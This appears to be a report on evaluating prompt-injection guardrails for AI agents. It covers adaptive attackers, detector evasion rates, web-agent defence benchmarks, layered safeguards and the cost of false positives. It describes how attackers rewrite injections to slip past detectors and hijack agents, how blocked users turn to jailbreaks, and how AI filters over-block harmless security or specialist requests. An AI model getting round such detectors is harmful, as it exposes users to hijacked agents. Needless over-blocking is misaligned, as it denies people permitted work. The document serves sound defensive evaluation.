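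A detection rate measured on a fixed list of attacks is an upper bound on the rate against an attacker who can retry, because that attacker can start with the listed attacks and revise the ones that fail. This assumes the attacker is at least as capable as the people who compiled the list. A product may detect a higher share of attacks from someone who pastes in old jailbreaks from a web forum.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares existing and new attacks on an agent that ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack CAISI tried in AgentDojo hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model on some of the user tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. CAISI measured how often the agent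 was hijacked, not how often a detector was evaded, but testing a guardrail only on known attacks can likewise understate how often new ones succeed.

### The chance of at least one evasion

Suppose that each attempt evades a detector with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so one outcome doesn't affect the next. The detector catches all K attempts with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one evasion is therefore:

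1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 2% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

| Chance of evasion per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 18% |

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for attacks on language models, but cautions that it may not apply when attackers adapt or requests differ in difficulty. Both are common, so the true chance can be well below or well above the formula's result.

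An attacker's chance of evading detection at least once is lower when the same attempts keep failing than when each attempt is independent. Many detectors give the same text the same score every time, so sending a flagged attack again achieves nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models gives the example of a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If a detector like this screens all the inboxes, the thousand emails are effectively one attempt. If it misses 2% of such emails, the chance that any copy gets through is 2%, whereas a thousand independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. But if one copy gets through, the email reaches every inbox.

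The chance of at least one success in repeated attempts is also lower when some cases are harder than others. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 4% of attempts in half of the cases and never in the other half. The average is 2%, but after 100 attempts on each case, the attacker has succeeded at least once in only 49% of cases, compared with 87% if every attempt had a 2% chance. CAISI saw a similar effect when its staff tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. It would have reached almost 100% if every attempt had a 57% chance.

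Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 fit the formula less well. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios while detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, screened the tool results. The attacker succeeded on 2.05% of attempts. If the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally difficult, it would be expected to succeed at least once in about 39 scenarios, but it did so in 18.

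Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that an attacker's chance of success varies between harmful requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under their formula, after many attempts, the share of requests not yet broken falls roughly in proportion to N^−α, where N is the number of attempts and α depends on how many requests are very hard. With an α of 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by 60%.

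Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They measured harmful answers from models, so a guardrail vendor would have to check that the method also works for its detector. They also found that one attack method did worse than another on a single attempt but better after 15 attempts. Testing each attack only once can therefore rank attacks, and probably defences, in the wrong order.

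Attempts are not independent when the attacker learns from failed ones. The chance of success then rises with each attempt, and the formula with the original 2% gives too low an answer. The attacker can also learn on a different system. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, and some kinds of attack worked across many models and situations. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones. An attacker who already has such an attack may need only one attempt on the real target.

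### Evasion and compromise

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* that attackers could evade six prominent detection systems, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, with success rates of up to 100%. These rates measure evasion, and an attack that evades a detector compromises the application only if the application then does what the attacker wanted.

Attacks can evade a detector more often yet succeed less often. Biswas used a program to rewrite injections so that detectors would miss them. The share that Prompt Guard 2 missed rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, but the share of attacks that worked fell from 38.5% to 15.4%. A tester who counted only evasions would have reported that the detector failed almost completely, without noticing that most of the rewritten attacks didn't work.

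Biswas tested whether the attacks worked by running them on two open language models and checking the output for each injection's intended effect. Biswas also ran the same documents without injections and subtracted the rate at which the effect still appeared. This is sensible, since a model might translate a passage or add an emoji without any attack.

The definition of success can affect an attack's measured success rate more than the attack itself does. Nguyen and colleagues found that one jailbreak method succeeded 96.0% of the time if any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% of the time if a language model had to judge the answer specific and convincing. They also put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model, 100 times each without any jailbreak. Every request produced a success under the refusal-phrase test, and half did under the stricter test.

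Retrying also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, 100 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Testers who allow many attempts should therefore check the successes by hand or use a criterion that a computer can verify exactly, such as whether a file was downloaded.

### Defences for web agents

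*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for agents that use websites. Computer-use agents see only screenshots and click on positions on the screen. Browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The defences come from published research, so the results don't measure any commercial guardrail, but several of the defences are detectors that do the same job.

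The researchers built 180 attack pages for each type of agent by combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three goals. The goals were to make the agent download a file, type into a fake login form or grant a permission. The files were harmless and the credentials invented. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful step before the defence raised an alarm. The study therefore measured compromise, which against a detector also required evading it until that step.

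The non-adaptive attacker used fixed pages and had no information about the defence. The adaptive attacker, a language model, had a description of how the defence worked but no access to the defence's weights. It could try up to ten versions of each page and received feedback after each one. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times, for a total of 540 runs per defence and agent type. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against some of the defences.

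| Defence | Browser-use, fixed pages | Browser-use, adapted pages | Computer-use, fixed pages | Computer-use, adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not reported | 92.0% | not reported |
| Embedding-I, an image classifier | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| WARD-2B, a detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks proposed actions | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
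| ICD, which adds examples to the agent's prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard is the clearest example of what a static test can miss. It looked like by far the best defence on the fixed pages, but after at most ten attempts per page, attacks on browser-use agents succeeded about five times as often.

WARD-2B, by contrast, failed mainly because the attacks were unfamiliar, since it missed nearly all the new pages before anyone adapted them. On older pop-ups with openly malicious instructions, both WARD-2B and SnapGuard had cut successful attacks on browser-use agents to zero. A vendor that tested either detector only on those pop-ups could have advertised 100% protection.

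Some of the increase in success under adaptive attack must have come from pages that were better at persuading the agent, rather than from evasion. Embedding-I raised no alarms on the fixed pages, so the attacker had nothing to evade, yet the success rate still rose by five to six points with the adapted pages. The study has no results for adaptive attacks on an undefended agent, which would have shown how large this effect was.

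The agents ran on a small model. Without any defence, about 90% of the attacks on it succeeded, and a more cautious model might have resisted more of them. But the researchers also tested the pages that had worked on this model against two others. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in all 42 combinations of model, agent type and defence. The attacker had only ten attempts, and Zhang and colleagues note that a more persistent one could do better.

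They also retrained WARD-2B on the benchmark's attack pages, after which it stopped every attack on the fixed pages. But when the researchers replaced the attacks with harmless notices in the same pop-ups, its false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and from 1.1% to 76.7% for browser-use agents. On harmless versions of the older pop-ups, the rate rose from zero to more than 40%. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers report no new adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so its perfect score covers only the fixed pages.

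### Layers and updates

Vendors can reply that a guardrail is only one layer of protection and that they update it often. On its *Azure Prompt Shields* page, Mozilla.ai recommends treating Microsoft's filter as a useful signal within a wider defence. Anthropic likewise describes its classifiers as one of a set of safeguards that also includes access controls and safety training for the model.

Layered defenses catch more attacks if the layers fail on different ones. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Anthropic pairs its probes, which inspect tool results, with a classifier that inspects the agent's tool calls, and writes that an attack would have to "defeat both independently". To determine whether the errors are independent, a vendor has to run the same adaptive attack with neither layer, with each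 layer alone, and with both.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 provide part of this evidence. They count injections that the agent followed, so they measure compromise.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
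| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes prevented more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but fully protected only two more scenarios. Only the browser test used the probes and the tool-call classifier together. Its attacks came from earlier tests against an older model, so it is closer to a static test. No attack succeeded in its 110 scenarios, but the true success rate could still be as high as 2.7%.

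Defense layers can also interfere with each other. In the coding tests, a separate safety classifier sent most requests to an older Claude model instead of Fable 5.1. Without the probes, all the successful attacks were on requests that the older model handled.

The case for layers is stronger when somebody responds to the alarms. At a 2% chance of evasion per attempt, an attacker sets off 49 alarms on average before the first success. If the operator suspends the account after five alarms, the attacker has only about a 10% chance of getting through before that. A vendor that relies on this argument should show how quickly its customers act on repeated alarms. Suspension won't help much against an attacker who practises elsewhere, or who plants injections in web pages and has no account to suspend.

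Updates can greatly reduce attack success. Anthropic tested old and new safeguards for its browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. For Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the new ones. But attackers also improve. In the coding tests above, a stronger attacker raised the attack success rate with probes in place from 2.05% to 12.80%. A vendor that relies on frequent updates should therefore repeat the adaptive search after each one and publish the false-positive rate with the result. It could also report how long it usually takes to block a newly discovered attack.

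### What a robustness claim must state

A claim that a guardrail resists adaptive attackers needs at least five pieces of information:

- What the attacker knew, including whether they understood how the detector works and saw its score or verdict after each attempt.
- How many attempts they had for each case. Anthropic reports a success rate of about 0.1% for single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, but 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.
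- What counted as success. This could be evading the detector or compromising the application, and the vendor should also say who or what made the judgement.
- Which version of the product they attacked, with its settings and the model behind it.
- The false-positive rate of that same version at the same settings, on benign text of the kind it will screen.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, and comparing attacks only when they have the same budget. A vendor could meet all these requirements in three sentences: "Attackers who knew the design of version 3.2 and saw every verdict had 100 attempts at each of 200 scenarios. They made the agent send money in 14 scenarios. At the same settings, version 3.2 wrongly flagged 0.4% of 5,000 benign tool results."

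## What false positives cost deployers

Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% can produce many false alarms, because it applies to every benign text that a guardrail screens, and in most applications benign texts far outnumber attacks. Each false alarm may cause anything from a short delay to a failed task or the loss of a customer.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose an application receives one million requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its guardrail detects 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of benign requests. It therefore flags 98 attacks and about 5,000 benign requests, so only about 1.9% of its alerts are attacks. The table repeats the calculation for larger shares of attacks.

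| Share of requests that are attacks | Attacks flagged | Benign requests flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 4,995 | 16.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 4,950 | 66.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 98,000 | 4,500 | 95.6% |

With this guardrail, half the alerts are real when about one request in 200 is an attack. When only one in 10,000 is an attack, even a guardrail that caught every attack would raise the share of real alerts only to 2.0%. To make half the alerts real at that rate, the vendor would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.01%. A flagged request is still about 190 times as likely to be an attack as an average one, but almost all flagged requests are harmless.

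Shire and Kim did the same calculation in PIDS-Bench for a detector with an F1 of 0.988. Its precision was 89.3% when one prompt in ten was an attack, 43.1% at one in 100 and 7.0% at one in 1,000.

### From flagged texts to interrupted tasks

False alarms add up over an agent's task in the same way as an attacker's repeated attempts. If a guardrail wrongly flags a share f of benign texts and the errors are independent, the share of benign tasks of n texts with at least one false alarm is:

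1 − (1 − f)^n

| False-positive rate per text | 5 texts per task | 20 texts | 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, false alarms interrupt an agent that reads 20 texts per task in nearly one benign task in ten. Web agents can face much higher rates. In *BrowseSafe++*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the frontier models, but wrongly flagged between 3.8% and 4.8% of benign pages, depending on the page format. By the same calculation, a 3.8% rate would cause a false alarm in more than half of benign tasks that involve 20 pages.

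Liu reports both the share of benign tool results flagged and the share of tasks with at least one flag, so the formula can be checked. Tasks averaged 3.5 tool results in AgentDojo and 2.3 in τ-bench.

| Detector and benchmark | Results flagged | Tasks stopped, by the formula | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
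| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), AgentDojo | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% |

The formula works well for ProtectAI v2 on AgentDojo but overestimates three of the other results by 11 to 20 points. One reason is that false alarms cluster. A detector that tends to flag the format of one tool's records may flag several of them in the same task, and the later flags stop no additional tasks. Using the average number of results per task also inflates the estimate when some tasks are much longer than others.

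When false positives cluster in the same tasks, a detector that flags more texts than another can still interrupt fewer tasks. Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more results than ProtectAI v2 but stopped far fewer tasks. The formula assumes that false positives are independent. Without that assumption, a false positive rate of 0.5% on tasks of 20 texts could interrupt anywhere from 0.5% of tasks, if every text in each affected task were flagged, to 10%, if no task had more than one flagged text. Deployers should therefore count interrupted tasks directly and use the formula only for a first estimate.

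Liu counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of its results. In a deployment that only removes the flagged text, some of these tasks would still succeed because the agent wouldn't need that text.

### Over-defence and the NotInject test

Many false alarms come from over-defence, which means flagging benign text because it resembles an attack in wording or form. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a code warning. ProtectAI v2 classified the question as an injection, apparently because of the word "ignore".

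Li and Liu built the NotInject test set to measure false positives triggered by words typical of attacks. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in ordinary prompts, and looked for words that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113 trigger words. The model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words, and the researchers checked them all by hand.

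| Detector, as tested in 2024 | NotInject prompts wrongly flagged | Attacks detected in other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged all but three of the 339 harmless prompts, so its 97.1% detection rate is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from benign text. Llama Guard 3 had almost no false alarms but missed most attacks. InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, and Liu found that it gives the same scores as PIGuard.

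Newer guardrails do better on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. IBM's Granite model flagged 1.8% and 10.6%, respectively. These models mainly classify harmful content, so a low false positive rate is less impressive for them than for an injection detector.

Testing on NotInject can also reveal false positives that an ordinary benign set misses. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) extended an open-source detector with a component that compares a prompt's word sequence with those of known attacks. On Deepset's prompts, the component raised F1 from 0.033 to 0.378 and added no false positives among 56 benign prompts. On NotInject, it raised the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%.

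A language model wrote the NotInject sentences around chosen words, so they may not resemble what customers type. Li and Liu warn that NotInject could understate over-defence in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to test detectors on a wider range of difficult benign text. They trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts: a simple model that weighs single words and word pairs, and fine-tuned versions of the small language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also tested two open injection detectors, ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI, and two models they class as general safety filters, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 1B.

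Shire and Kim's hard-benign set has 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. They took 872 from three public collections of chats and instructions, selecting them by topic without looking at what any detector flagged. They wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks, in eight groups that included security lessons, technical documentation and role play. Two people independently checked 200 of the labels and agreed on 199.

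| Detector, at its default threshold | F1 on the main test | Public prompts wrongly flagged | Purpose-written prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-based model | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

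Of the two detectors with an F1 above 0.98, one flagged about a third of the public prompts and the other nearly half. Their F1 scores stayed high because the main test contained mostly everyday benign prompts, of which DeBERTa flagged only 1.2%. The main test also came from the same sources as the training data, which favours the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained.

Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on five training runs of each detector and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rates averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-based model.

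In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the hard-benign prompts a score of 0.9 or more and 62.8% a score of 0.1 or less. Because few scores fell in between, a moderate change of threshold affects few prompts, and at a very high threshold the model starts to miss attacks. Deployers can reduce false positives further if they accept more missed attacks. DistilBERT could bring false positives on the whole hard-benign set down to 5%, but it then caught only 78.9% of attacks.

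The word-based model's weights are readable, so they show how such errors can arise. Words such as "disregard", "system" and "instructions" raise a prompt's attack score, but people also use them when discussing security. The model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Shire and Kim suspect that the two language models rely on similar cues but did not test this directly. Sentence form also matters, as DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that contained constructions such as "act as a", compared with 24.7% of the rest.

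Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless, security-related prompts to the training data. DeBERTa's false-positive rate on the purpose-written prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts it barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. A vendor that tested only on prompts like the ones it had added would wrongly conclude that it had fixed over-defence. Adding prompts that resemble the public ones might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't try this.

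A detector can flag far fewer than a third of such prompts. ProtectAI v2 flagged 8.3% of the public ones while catching 85.8% of attacks in the main test, although it did very badly on Liu's tool results. The training data may have made the problem worse. A language model had rewritten all the benign training prompts, whereas many of the public test prompts were in chatbot users' own words, so the detectors may have reacted partly to an unfamiliar style.

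The hard-benign rates don't predict the false-positive rate for ordinary traffic, because only some of an application's benign requests resemble the public prompts. If that share is s, the overall false-positive rate is roughly s times the hard-benign rate plus (1 − s) times the everyday rate. For DeBERTa, that gives 1.5% if one benign request in 100 is security-related and 7.3% if one in five is. A software company's help desk would therefore have to take the problem into account, though a cookery site could ignore it.

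Other subjects can cause false alarms. DistilBERT flagged 0.2% of benign medical texts but 25.4% of benign legal ones. The legal figure varied a lot between training runs.

### What a false alarm costs

Few companies seem to have published figures on the problems false positives cause them in live use. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic and cover filters it built for its own products, mainly to stop misuse or dangerous actions. They show how people and agents respond to false positives but don't measure any guardrail sold to other companies.

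Users whose requests are wrongly blocked may rephrase them, complain or leave. Specialists are often the worst affected. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26.1% of those from GPQA, a much harder one. Larger versions of the filters generally made fewer of these errors.

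When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. A less capable model answered them instead, which is less disruptive than a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update two months later that reduced switches to the less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic doesn't say what share of users' requests had been switched before the update.

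Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks a reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase in false positives. It had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of them while it refined its filters.

Blocked users may also look for a way around the filter. In Netskope's *Why Native AI Guardrails Fail SecOps* (2026), Ray Canzanese, the company's head of threat research, describes trying jailbreaks or switching models when work is blocked. Netskope sells guardrails that compete with the built-in ones, so it has a commercial interest in criticizing them. If staff switch to a model their employer doesn't monitor, though, the false alarm has reduced security as well as convenience.

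In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a classifier rather than the user checks potentially risky actions, such as shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. If every block ended the session and errors were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 checked calls would end because of a false positive. Anthropic instead returns the refusal to the agent with an explanation, and the agent usually finds another way. The agent stops for human help only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

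Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would cause at least one block in about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls each.

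In the example of one million requests, a team that spent two minutes on each alert in a review queue would need 170 hours to find 98 attacks, and it might miss many of them. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

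The study is limited evidence about guardrail alerts because the testers weren't working on their own projects, they saw routine permission requests instead of alerts, and Anthropic was promoting the automated alternative. But a queue in which 98% of alerts are false would put reviewers in a similar position. If they recognised only 13.6% of the 98 attacks the guardrail flagged, the guardrail and reviewers together would stop about 13 of the original 100.

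False positives can lead staff to switch a filter off. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. These figures concern permission requests, but the same arithmetic applies to a guardrail. If a quarter of traffic skips a filter that detects 98% of attacks, and attacks are spread evenly across traffic, the overall detection rate falls to 73.5%.

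Screening delays every text, even when the verdict is right. In Li and Liu's 2024 test, several small detectors took about 15 milliseconds per text, Lakera's hosted service took 710 milliseconds, and GPT-4o took nearly eight seconds. Hosted services have probably become faster since. At 100 milliseconds per check, 20 checks in sequence add two seconds to a task.

### Choosing between misses and false alarms

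Logging a flag, the mildest response, interrupts nobody but stops no attacks. A stronger response is to warn the agent. In Claude Code, a separate detector screens tool results, and when it flags a possible injection, the agent receives the text with a warning to treat it with suspicion. A false alarm then does little harm, but protection depends on the agent heeding the warning, which it may not do. In 74% of the cases in *BrowseSafe++* where a model followed an injected instruction, the same model recognised that injection as an attack in a separate test. Those models received no warning, though, so one might have helped.

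Blocking makes most sense where a missed detection would do serious harm. Claude Code, for example, checks shell commands with its action classifier but lets the agent read files without that check. Deployers can also vary strictness by user. Anthropic offers approved security professionals and organisations several tiers of access for cybersecurity work, though it says they may still see blocks on permitted tasks. Shire and Kim warn that if thresholds depend on a text's format, attackers who control the format could choose the one with the most lenient threshold.

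Deployers can also send uncertain cases to a slower model or a person, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* suggests. This works only if the detector's mistakes have uncertain scores, but most of DeBERTa's false alarms in PIDS-Bench scored above 0.9. Claude Code's classifier avoids the problem by rechecking everything that its first stage flags. The fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of real tool calls, and the slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%. However, the second stage also raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

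Deployers can compare such options by putting a price on each error. *Security* (2018), a paper on how often to run security checks, describes this as a common way to assess a security measure's effect on a company's budget. The expected cost per request is:

p × (1 − D) × M + (1 − p) × F × A + S

Here p is the base rate, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. A is the cost of a false alarm, S is the cost of screening one request, and M is the average cost of a missed attack, including the many that do no harm because the model ignores them.

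The table compares Gate AI's two published operating points as an example. It assumes one million requests, 100 attacks and an invented cost of $2 per false alarm. It leaves out the cost of screening, which is the same at both thresholds.

| Setting | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total if a miss costs $10,000 | Total if a miss costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 100 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
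| 95.4% detection, 1.0% false positives | 4.6 | 9,999 | $66,000 | $250,000 |
| 98.9% detection, 4.2% false positives | 1.1 | 41,996 | $95,000 | $139,000 |

The setting with fewer false alarms is cheaper if a miss costs less than about $18,300, and the one with fewer misses is cheaper if it costs more. The same company could therefore sensibly use the first setting for an agent that summarises articles and the second for an agent that makes payments.

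The results are uncertain because deployers usually have to guess the base rate of attacks and the cost of missing one, and a determined attacker can push the detection rate far below the published one. Deployers can measure the false-positive rate much more reliably because they have plenty of benign traffic to test on.

### A trial on the deployer's own traffic

A trial can start in log-only mode, with the guardrail connected at every point where it will later run. The guardrail should receive text exactly as the application will send it, including field names and labels, because Liu found that these can change the false-positive rate severalfold. A week of traffic may be enough for a busy application, but the sample should include rare tasks and the users most likely to trigger false alarms, such as security staff and lawyers.

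Only the flagged texts have to be read. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 10,000 texts produce about 50 false alarms, and one person can check the flagged texts in an afternoon. If one text in 10,000 is an attack, treating all the unflagged texts as benign hardly changes the measured false-positive rate. For agents, replaying known tool calls in a clean copy of the system, as Liu did, avoids this small uncertainty.

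The deployer should then measure the share of texts flagged, the share of tasks with at least one flag and the share of users affected. A rate of 0.5% could mean that many users each see an occasional false alarm or that one department can hardly work. Grouping the false alarms by tool and subject also shows which have a simple fix, such as removing a record's formatting before the check.

A deployer who uses the trial to choose a threshold should check that threshold on a second batch of traffic. The trial can't measure the detection rate, because nobody knows which attacks passed unflagged. To measure it, the deployer has to plant attacks in copies of the same texts and run the detector on them at the chosen threshold.

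The deployer can then start by blocking only the riskiest actions, where a miss would do the most harm. Users need an easy way to report a wrong block, and the deployer should track how often they ask for exemptions or turn the filter off. If those numbers rise, the deployer probably gave too little weight to false alarms.
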